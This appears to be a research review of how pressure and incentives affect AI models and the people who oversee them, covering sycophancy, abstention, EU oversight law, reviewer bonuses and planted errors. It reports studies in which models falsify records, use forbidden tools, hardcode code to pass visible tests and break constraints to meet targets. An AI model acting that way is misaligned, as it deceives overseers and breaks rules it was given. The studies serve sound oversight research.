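Larger models respond more. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would still have scored higher by never answering, as would participants in the film experiments. In another experiment Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure to answer.

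Penalizing wrong answers during training changes how often models abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* gave models a point for each right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for each wrong answer. Different penalties produced models with different levels of caution. These models, each trained with one penalty, did better than a single model trained to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt stated.

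Developers can also use a separate program to estimate the chance that a model's answer is right and withhold the answer if the chance is too low. In Moon's tests, this worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon tuned the program on one set of questions and used it on another, it did worse than the line at a threshold of 75%.

### Advice from another AI system

Models increasingly receive advice from other models, so they can overrely or underrely on it as people do. Introzzi had Google's Gemini estimate the prices of 60 London properties from photos and a description, with advice from ChatGPT. In one version of the experiment, Introzzi artificially made ChatGPT's estimates about twice as accurate. The anchoring ratio measures how much closer to the advice the estimates ended up:

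> **Anchoring ratio = 1 − (distance from the advice when advised ÷ distance from the advice when working alone)**

With the improved advice, Gemini's ratio was 0.33 when it saw the advice from the start and 0.35 when it made its own estimate first. For people whose adviser was better than them by a similar factor, the ratios were 0.70 and 0.66. Gemini's average error fell from about £66,000 to £45,000, but copying the advice would have reduced it to £33,000, so by that measure Gemini gave the advice too little weight. However, its instructions did not state how accurate the adviser was, so it had no direct evidence that the advice deserved more weight. When ChatGPT's estimates were no better than Gemini's, the advice made almost no difference to Gemini's accuracy.

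Introzzi ran each arrangement only once, so the comparison with people is tentative. Other models take advice more readily. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), models that searched for information or acted in a simulated environment followed most of their AI adviser's suggestions exactly or in part. But the researchers had trained the adviser to be useful, so this result isn't evidence that the models relied on it too much.

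None of these experiments varied the stakes, so there is hardly any evidence on whether pressure changes how much a model relies on AI advice. The setup in *Under the Influence* (2026) would suit such a test. Models browse websites, merge code or shop online while an AI adviser that can identify the best option gives helpful or misleading advice. Researchers could tell the models that the stakes are high in half of the tasks, record what each model chooses without advice, and compute RAIR and RSR as they do for people.

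### Users who insist

A user who keeps contradicting a model also puts pressure on it. Researchers call the tendency to give in sycophancy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question, and then the user pushed a particular answer three times.

Plain repetition persuaded the model in 15.0% of conversations. Emotional appeals and bad arguments, such as an appeal to authority, succeeded slightly less often, and the rate across all 13 kinds of pressure was 13.2%. Whether the model was persuaded depended far more on what the user wanted it to accept than on how the user asked.

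| What the user pushed | Share of conversations in which the model ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted only by combining many clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

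Agreeing with a personal choice isn't necessarily an error, but on the puzzles the user was always wrong. Most concessions there came on puzzles the model could not solve. On the harder kind, models gave way in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5% when they could. Much of this behaviour therefore looks less like flattery, because a model with no answer of its own has some reason to defer to a confident user.

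When Yang and colleagues reran two of the models at maximum reasoning, the rates at which the models gave way on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

A model that accepts a false answer under pressure can still answer correctly in a different conversation. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) first checked that small models could answer a factual question in two wordings, then contradicted them up to four times with growing insistence. After Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false answer, it answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when the whole argument was still in its context, and in 42 of 46 when the context held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The argument affected later answers less in most of the other models.

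### Targets, bonuses and rules

At work, pressure to hit a target can conflict with a rule. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) presented people and models with 1,200 business dilemmas of this kind. In one, a large customer threatens to leave unless the company builds a custom feature that company policy forbids. The person or model could follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior.

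Without added pressure, people followed the rule in 71.8% of cases. Under different kinds of pressure, they followed it in only 42.0% to 52.0% of cases. A personal incentive, such as a bonus or promotion for keeping the customer, raised rule-breaking from 10.9% to 20.1%. People broke the rule most often, in 33.4% of cases, under social pressure, such as when an executive privately approved an exception and promised to "take full responsibility". That fits the theory that fear of blame makes people follow recommendations, since the executive had offered to take the blame.

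GPT-5 mainly responded to pressure by referring the decision to a superior, which it did in 31.3% of cases without added pressure and 54.0–72.0% with it. When a bonus was on offer, GPT-5 and two similar models broke the rule in only 0.6–4.0% of cases. Kawarada and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages self-serving behaviour. The prompts may also have made the conflict of interest so obvious that the bonus acted as a warning.

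These figures don't show that GPT-5 made better decisions than people. The researchers designed the rules to be imperfect, and people disagreed so much about the right choice that no answer key was possible. Nobody received a real bonus, so the human figures describe what people said they would do.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, studied clearer violations in seven open models. In one set of tasks, the models filled in records, such as tax returns, from fixed facts. Adding a sentence that linked the result to the interests of the model's role or client reduced the average share of false records from 36.7% to 32.5%. Adding a sentence that stated the desired result increased false records in 16 combinations of model and task, reduced them in nine and made no difference in ten.

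Other conditions had a much more consistent effect. When the prompt replaced the normal filing rule with an internal one that contradicted the facts, false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. In another set of tasks, the model had a normal tool and a risky one that the prompt warned against. When the normal tool failed permanently rather than temporarily, use of the risky tool rose in 18 of 21 combinations and fell in none.

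Qi and colleagues conclude that pressure did not consistently raise or lower violations, but they count only conditions that change the stakes or the goal as pressure. A broken tool is also a form of performance pressure, because it makes a result harder to achieve, and it reliably led to more violations. Qi and colleagues cite a similar result from another experiment, *Instrumental Choices*, in which blocking the honest route raised misconduct by 15.7 points and high stakes had no comparable effect.

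Programming experiments also suggest that permission to take a shortcut matters more than stress. In *Under pressure*, Usman gave a tiny model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, programming tasks that had no honest solution. Some follow-up messages were calm, while others conveyed urgency, shame or a threat to cancel the project. The message labelled "pressure" said that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable" if the code passed the visible tests.

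Words associated with shortcuts, such as "hardcode", appeared in 11 of 20 final replies after that message, three after the urgent message, two after the threat and none after the calm one. Counting words is a crude measure because a model could use "hardcode" while refusing to do it. Only three of the 11 or so suspect programs behaved like real shortcuts, passing every visible test but failing hidden ones.

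AI models often break rules on longer tasks when they have a performance target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs with such targets. Some versions of the jobs demanded a particular result, and others only rewarded it. The models violated ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most had rates of at least 25%. Some models later judged their own actions to be unethical, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain all the violations.

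Both versions included a target, so those rates don't show how many violations the target caused. Measuring that requires running the same jobs with less pressure or none. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) compares low and high pressure on tasks with fixed limits, such as a budget or a safety rule. In a low-pressure example, the model refuses to continue because it cannot reach the goal within the rules.

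### How models compare with people

People and AI models differ most clearly in how they respond to money. Pay helped people on the mazes, and pay combined with feedback helped them on the reasoning puzzles, but a promised payment did not help models. A personal bonus also made people more willing to break a rule, while the leading models almost never broke one when a bonus was offered.

People and models are more alike when checking is difficult. How easily people could find an error mattered more than pay on the mazes, and how easily models could find one mattered more than the user's tone on Yang and colleagues' puzzles. Switching off a model's reasoning is the closest of these conditions to a real deadline. It led to more wrong answers, as the 30-second limit did for people on the reasoning puzzles.

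Permission from someone in charge also affected both people and models. An executive's approval led people to break rules, and an internal reporting rule led models to falsify records. In *GAIN*, the model Gemma 3 justified breaking a rule by arguing that an executive's instruction meant senior management had already dealt with the matter.

### Model size and date

Newer models give way to insistent users less often. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in scripted conversations. In one, a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, a user asks for a false doctor's note and then says their job depends on it. Models that scored higher on a public measure of capability gave way less often, with correlations of −0.64 in conversations like the first and −0.69 in those like the second. The same pattern appeared within most companies' models, so differences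 between companies do not fully explain it.

Parikh could not separate the effects of capability and release date, because the two are strongly correlated (0.92). Newer models might resist pressure because they reason better or because developers have started training them to resist it. If capability is the cause, a small new model would still yield easily to pressure.

In some model families, larger models seem to accept fewer false corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested small models and found that those in the Qwen 3.5 family accepted a false correction in 89.7% of cases at 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 82.6% at 4 billion and 55.4% at 9 billion. But Llama 3.2 accepted about 96% at both 1 and 3 billion. These rates are far above the 1.3% that Yang and colleagues found for established facts. Yang and colleagues tested much larger models, but they also used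 better-known facts, and the users in Dutta and colleagues' study added an appeal to authority at the end.

Larger size does not always protect a model from a bad instruction. Usman gave two sizes of Qwen 3.5 an impossible task, with either calm messages or a message permitting a shortcut. In the calm conversations, the 2-billion-parameter model acknowledged that the task was impossible in 15 of 20 cases, compared with 8 of 20 for the 0.8-billion-parameter model. After the message permitting a shortcut, those figures fell to two and zero.

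## Experiments that pay people to check AI output

AI companies pay people to judge what their models write, and they use the judgments to train and test the models. Experiments on this kind of work resemble human oversight more than experiments with mazes or price estimates do, because the participants' whole job is to decide whether the AI is right.

### A bonus for fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked online workers to judge whether individual sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. All the workers could search the web, and some groups also had an AI fact-checker that split the sentence into claims, quoted web pages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Panels of three specially trained raters supplied the answer key.

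Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure. It was right on only 60.5% of these, compared with 67.3% for people working alone, so anyone who copied its verdicts would do worse than they did.

Some workers could earn a bonus of an hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. Among people without AI help, those offered the bonus got 68.9% of the uncertain sentences right. This differed by 1.6 percentage points from the accuracy of those not offered it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who saw the AI's search results and quotations but no verdict, accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Accuracy was also slightly lower with the bonus among people who saw the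 AI's quotations, reasoning and verdicts.

Among people working alone, the bonus had an effect only on sentences that the AI got wrong. Their accuracy on these sentences was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). These sentences were also harder for people, so the bonus may have made them keep trying when a quick search was not enough.

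People who saw the AI's verdicts showed no such improvement. The reported statistics imply that, with or without the bonus, they were right on a little over 40% of the sentences the AI got wrong. The bonus therefore did not reduce overreliance, even though people working without the AI could find some of the same errors when offered a bonus.

### An all-or-nothing threshold

Someone who is right about two-thirds of the time is unlikely to earn a bonus that requires 80% accuracy. People in these experiments completed about 14 ratings an hour. If the threshold applied to each hour's work, they would need 12 right answers out of 14 to earn the bonus. A person with 67.3% accuracy would reach that about 11% of the time, and a person with 75% accuracy would reach it 28% of the time.

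Doing fewer ratings would help more. Someone who stopped after six would need only five right answers, and at 67.3% accuracy would pass about 36% of the time without checking more carefully. Workers' real chances were probably higher, because they also rated some sentences where the AI was more confident and probably did better on those. Workers slowed down when a bonus was available. They may have spent the extra time checking, but the rule also gave people who expected to miss the threshold a reason to submit fewer ratings.

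The timing of the experiments adds another uncertainty. The researchers tested the bonus without AI help at the same time as the groups without bonuses, but they ran the two AI-assisted bonus groups a week later. For people with AI help, the measured effect of the bonus therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed during that week. Unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences later rose to 74.1% as the pool of workers gained practice. If some of that improvement came during that week, the delay made the bonus look more effective than it was.

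### Quotations without a verdict

Changing what the AI fact-checker displayed worked better. Showing people search results and quotations, with no bonus, raised their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, so the quotations did no detectable harm.

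When the AI's reasoning and verdicts were added, people answered correctly 86% of the time if the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 69.8%. Showing people an argument for each verdict avoided overreliance, but accuracy was only 64.9%, perhaps because there was so much to read.

Quotations take longer to use than a verdict because the reader still has to decide what they prove, and that may be why they worked. With a verdict, people could finish without reading the evidence, and even an extra hour's pay did not stop them from doing so.

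The researchers also let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave the other sentences to several people, who voted on each one. This arrangement was right 89.3% of the time when the voters had no AI help and 91.3% when they had the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

Once the workers had more practice, however, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that helps beginners may therefore become useless or harmful once they gain experience.

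### Correcting emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) chose a task with clearer rules than fact-checking, which can call for judgment about sources, and gave it to far more people. Their 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

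Half of the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to the number of figures people rejected. The bonus averaged 7.5 pence per person offered it, about 4% of the basic pay. Participants also had no way to know how well the others were doing, so they could not tell whether a little more care would win the bonus.

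Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including age and sex. About 1,200 participants had taken a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the less sceptical half.

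This does not show that making staff distrust AI could improve their checking. Beck and colleagues did not assign people their attitudes, and sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better checkers. The researchers also tried to change people's expectations of the AI by showing some participants three correct figures at the start and others three wrong ones, but both groups treated the remaining seven figures in much the same way.

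A small amount of extra work, typing in the right value after rejecting a figure, had a clearer effect than the bonus. When participants had to do this, they rejected fewer figures, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. In the effort model, the extra typing means that rejecting a figure takes more effort than accepting it, so a doubtful reviewer has a reason to accept it.

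### Questions beyond the checker's knowledge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have answered such questions alone.

In the first experiment, 192 people questioned a chatbot about four problems, each with two possible answers. Beforehand, they knew only that it was right most of the time. The chatbot's first answers were right on three of the four problems (75%). People's final answers were 71% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting all of its first answers.

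Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but how to earn it was unclear. Another AI model would imitate the way they questioned the chatbot, and they would get the money if this raised accuracy on similar problems by at least ten percentage points. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect. Nobody earned it, although one person's strategy fell short by less than a percentage point.

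The second experiment offered a much simpler reward. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to judge 48 written answers from GPT-4, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. The first wave earned $17.50 per question regardless of accuracy. The second wave earned the same, plus $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions. Average accuracy was 72–74% in the first wave's two groups and 74–75% in the second wave's.

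That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pay because the researchers did not assign people to waves at random and also rewrote the instructions. The maximum bonus of $675 also overstates how much people could gain by checking GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers could expect about $506. Researching all 45 questions perfectly would have taken about 15 hours and added only $169.

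Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, it costs more to keep people checking an AI's output as the AI improves. The amount needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, so an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would require about 25 times as much pay as one that is wrong 25% of the time. More complex pay rules based only on accuracy can slow this growth but not stop it.

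The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes as the "human-AI contracting paradox". It is a mathematical result that assumes people care only about money and effort. That assumption might fit a freelancer paid by the answer, but it does not fit a nurse who checks a dose because a patient might be harmed.

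### A bonus for answering independently

An employer could pay extra for right answers that people reach without the AI, rather than for every right answer. Holstein and colleagues worked out how large this bonus should be using the effort model, in which people accept AI answers that are less accurate than their own because thinking takes effort.

They add a bonus θ (theta), which the person receives only after choosing to solve the case alone and getting it right. This raises the average value of solving alone by θ × P_H, so the acceptance rule becomes

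> **P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)**

The threshold matches the person's own accuracy, P_H, when θ × P_H equals λ, the effort of solving the case:

> **θ = λ/P_H**

The bonus has to be larger than the value of the effort it compensates for, because people receive it only when they are right. In the earlier example, the person is right 80% of the time, the stakes are 30 cents and the effort is worth 6 cents, so the correct bonus is 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5 cents. With that bonus, the person accepts the AI's answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right, instead of 60%.

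Doubling the bonus to 15 cents would raise the threshold to 100%, and the person would reject every AI that ever makes a mistake. The right bonus also depends on the case. If the person has only a 40% chance of solving a case, the formula gives 15 cents for the same effort. A single bonus for every case will therefore be too large for some and too small for others. An employer can't directly observe the effort or the person's chance of success.

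### Two bonuses compared

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on their 30 distorted photographs, with 60 people in each of three groups. The first group received no bonus for working alone. The second received a fixed bonus for doing so on any picture, and the third received a larger bonus only on the 15 pictures where the AI's confidence was below 50%. The maximum total was £1.80 in every group, so the bonuses came out of the ordinary reward.

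| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer, after accepting | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for a right answer, after choosing to solve | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI was unsure, otherwise 3p |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
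| Accuracy where they perform equally | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Pictures completed in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. The overall percentages probably exaggerate the change, because they give extra weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted. The average of the reported rates for the three types of picture still falls from 48% to 21% with the fixed bonus and to 33% with the targeted one.

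The targeted bonus seems most useful on pictures where people outperform the AI. Accuracy on these pictures rose by more than seven percentage points with this bonus, while the fixed bonus did not help. This fits the targeted bonus's aim of directing people's effort to cases where the AI is likely to fail.

However, the evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is much weaker than the evidence that it reduced reliance. The bonus raised overall accuracy by one point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test would give a t-value of about 0.5, when roughly 2 is needed for statistical significance. Holstein and colleagues report a t-value of 5.0, from a test that weights participants by the precision of their results. The fall in reliance is significant on the ordinary test, but even the accuracy gain on pictures where people outperform the AI is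 not.

People with the targeted bonus also completed fewer pictures and reported more mental strain. Multiplying the average number of pictures completed by the average accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. The AI was right on half the pictures. If it had answered the ones people did not reach, all three groups would have had about 18.6 right answers out of 30, so an employer with a fixed deadline would have gained almost nothing from either bonus.

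### Collecting the bonus with the AI's answer

The bonus is based on a model in which people who choose to solve a case actually solve it. In the experiment, people saw the AI's answer before making that choice. The answer disappeared when they clicked to solve the picture, but they could enter it from memory and collect the bonus if it was right.

Copying the AI's answer can be the most profitable option even when the bonus follows the formula exactly. Suppose the person in the earlier example has an AI that is right 70% of the time. Accepting its answer is worth 11 cents, and solving the case is worth 14 cents with the 7.5-cent bonus. Pretending to solve it and entering the AI's answer is worth 16.25 cents, minus the trouble of an extra click. The employer would see a worker who never accepts the AI's advice, but the decisions would be exactly as accurate as the AI's.

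With the fixed bonus, people chose to solve the picture and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time. Some of these matches were honest, because a person who recognised a dog that the AI had also recognised would give the same answer. People who solve more pictures will also match the AI more often. But some participants told the researchers they had chosen to solve pictures purely for the bonus, even when they thought the AI was right.

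The fixed bonus may also have been too generous. Since nobody could measure λ, Holstein and colleagues chose an amount meant to make accepting every answer and solving every picture equally profitable. They assumed that solving a picture would take 20 seconds, but people in the fixed-bonus group averaged about 11 seconds per picture, even though they solved most of them. With 11 seconds, the same calculation gives a bonus of about 0.6p instead of 3p, though the true figure would be somewhat higher because copying saves time.

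Targeting the bonus reduced the problem because people could not earn it when the AI was confident. Targeting relies on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy, which the researchers had ensured by adjusting the confidence scores beforehand. If an AI is confident but wrong, a targeted bonus pays people to check other answers instead. Hiding the AI's answer until people have given their own would prevent copying, but people would no longer save time by accepting good advice.

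### Why pay worked in some experiments

One possible reason for the failures is that people were already trying as hard as they could. Beck and colleagues favour this explanation for the emissions tables. Participants spent longer on each table than expected, and some sent messages saying they cared about the work. The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues left more room for improvement, since the lower rate was only one cent. But a limit on effort doesn't explain the fact-checking results, since the bonus made those workers slow down without making them significantly more accurate overall.

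Bonuses also fail if people don't expect to earn them. To earn one, the fact-checkers had to reach 80%, the people checking emissions figures had to finish in the top tenth, and the people questioning a chatbot needed a high rating from another AI model. But in the maze and photograph experiments, every additional right answer earned money. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) tested a similar contrast outside AI advice, paying participants $1 per social-media post either for running a reverse image search or for judging the post correctly. It reports that incentives improved both checking and judgment. Participants paid for searching could earn the full $4 whatever they concluded.

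A bonus within people's reach is not enough to make them more accurate, though. Recchia and colleagues paid their second wave of freelancers $15 for every right answer, yet these freelancers were about as accurate as the first wave. Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. More research of this kind would not necessarily have helped, because they lacked the knowledge to recognise which legal or medical details mattered.

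With the emissions tables, as with the mazes, the results depended largely on whether people could find the error. Participants caught 82% of the spelling mistakes and invented numbers, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to find.

Any benefit from the bonus should therefore appear mainly in the middle group, and an average over all the errors could hide it. Beck and colleagues assigned the bonus at random and knew which kind of error each table contained, so their data could show whether the bonus helped people catch figures from the wrong cell but not the harder errors.

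## Setting pay, time and workload for human oversight

Employers who use people to catch an AI system's errors decide what those people earn, how many cases they review and how long they have for each one. European law sets duties for this work but leaves these decisions almost entirely to employers.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some AI in regulated products and some systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on AI output.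 When a system identifies people remotely from physical features such as faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It does not mention pay, quotas or time per case.

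As of December 2026, neither article applies, because the EU postponed both in July. Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU postponed the articles partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Employers already have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI, but the July regulation weakened it, so they must now support the development of that knowledge rather than ensure it.

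The EU AI Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the bias also depends on workload and working conditions, which the deployer controls. They argue that deployers should share the duty to make overseers aware of it. That would be a modest requirement, since a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still have only ten seconds per case. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against the bias could make people override AI too often.

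Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong decision rarely proves that a reviewer relied too much on the AI, so Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. ProPublica reported an average of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna, which would be an obvious sign.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), which covers platforms for work such as food delivery, comes closer to regulating the pressure on overseers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10 requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight and protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A platform would probably break this rule if it punished a reviewer for overriding its software too often, but it might not if it set a demanding quota for all reviewers.

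### The Dagstuhl framework

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of what overseers need in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing a reviewer is not enough on its own.

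To monitor a system, people need the right information and must notice signs of a problem and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and acting must not take more time or effort than they can spare. Even a little extra effort can make people intervene less. In the experiment with emissions tables, people rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a correction.

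The framework also covers how the overseer's work is organised, including the time and resources available and who is responsible for what. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. When they applied the framework to a hiring process with two overseers, they found a risk that each might leave the checking to the other. The AI Act's two-person rule could have the same weakness.

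The framework does not include a recommended caseload or time per case for employers to use. Gaube and colleagues tried it on four kinds of work to see whether it was practical, but their trial doesn't show whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

### Why checking fades as AI improves

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI auditor that earns a reward for catching another AI's errors but bears a cost for every check. The better the other AI becomes, the less reason the auditor has to check it. The same reasoning applies to a person who gains something from each error caught, whether money, praise or the avoidance of blame. If we ignore false alarms and allow for checks that miss errors, checking pays only when

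> **Error rate × chance of catching an error × reward > cost of a check**

Suppose a check takes time and effort worth 10 cents. The table shows how large the reward must be.

| AI's error rate | Chance of catching an error | Product of the two rates | The reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | $2.00 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | $10.00 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.6% | $16.67 |

The bottom row accounts for people missing a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this effect in experiments where people look for a target in an image. When only 2% of images contain a target, people find a smaller share of the targets than when half do. They look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. An improvement in the AI can therefore make each check less worthwhile and also make people worse at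 checking.

An employer can pay more for each error caught without spending more overall if rewards are paid less often. Paying $10 after 1% of checks costs an average of 10 cents per check, the same as paying $2 after 5%. By contrast, Yin and colleagues showed that paying for every right answer becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

But rare, large rewards create other problems. With a 1% chance of a reward per check, a diligent reviewer has a 37% chance of earning nothing from 100 checks, and the employer then can't tell that person from someone who never looked. A $10 reward also tempts people to report errors that don't exist. The employer could charge reviewers for false alarms, but if they wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs and lose $1 each time, the $10 reward in the table has to rise to about $12.

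Skipping a check is sometimes sensible. If an uncaught error does $5 of damage, a check with a 1% chance of preventing it is worth 5 cents, which is less than the check costs. If the error does $1,000 of damage, the check is worth $10, but the reviewer may bear none of that damage. Incentives for oversight matter most when an error would seriously harm someone other than the reviewer.

### Planted errors

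An employer can make errors more common by adding some deliberately. If an AI is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, nine planted errors raise the rate to about 10%. At that rate, a $2 reward is again just enough for a reviewer who catches half of the errors. The employer also knows where the planted errors are, so it can measure how many each reviewer finds.

Airports already test baggage screeners by adding stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real luggage (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of them.

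Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, a tenth of which contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 screens with feedback, either all or half of which contained a T. The students then found more of the Ts on the original 250 screens, and false alarms remained rare. They also spent about 8% longer on screens without a T.

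However, the benefit was narrow. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two letters, planting one more often mainly helped people find that letter. An AI system's mistakes are far more varied, so planting invented numbers in reports may teach reviewers to find those without helping them notice a misapplied reporting rule, the hardest kind of error in the emissions tables.

Planted cases also take time. The 50 extra screens added 20% to the students' work. If a reviewer in an office missed a planted error, the software would have to remove it before it reached a customer or patient.

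Reviewers can raise their scores by learning to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted images. They estimate that 34% of such images look unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun lies in plain view on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. These screeners knew that every image contained a planted threat and had studied what to look for, so fewer fakes would stand out on an ordinary shift. But a screener who can spot even some of them will score better without being better at finding real weapons. An employer checking AI output could make planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes the AI has made.

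### Random re-checks and feedback

A second person could instead re-check a random sample of decisions, but the evidence for this is indirect. Holding the students accountable for accuracy helped them in the flight task, but the risk of being corrected did not clearly make tennis umpires more accurate overall. Becker and colleagues report that experiments in which two people search every image have had mixed results.

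Random re-checks give reviewers little incentive to check carefully when errors are rare. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a careful check catches half of the errors, and a second person re-checks 5% of cases and finds everything the reviewer missed. Skipping a check then raises the reviewer's risk of being caught missing an error by only 0.05 percentage points (2% × 50% × 5%). If a check costs the reviewer 10 cents, the penalty for a missed error would have to exceed $200 to make checking worthwhile.

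The employer could check whether reviewers did the work as well as whether they missed errors. If the re-check shows whether the reviewer opened the file and consulted the sources, anyone who skips a check has a 5% chance of being caught, and a penalty of just over $2 is enough to deter skipping. Reviewers could still get around this by opening the file without reading it.

Re-checking a 5% sample adds about 5% to the checking work, or more if the re-check is more thorough than the first check. The sample should include overrides, because if only accepted cases are re-checked, reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. Umpires similarly shifted towards the call that caused less trouble when it was wrong.

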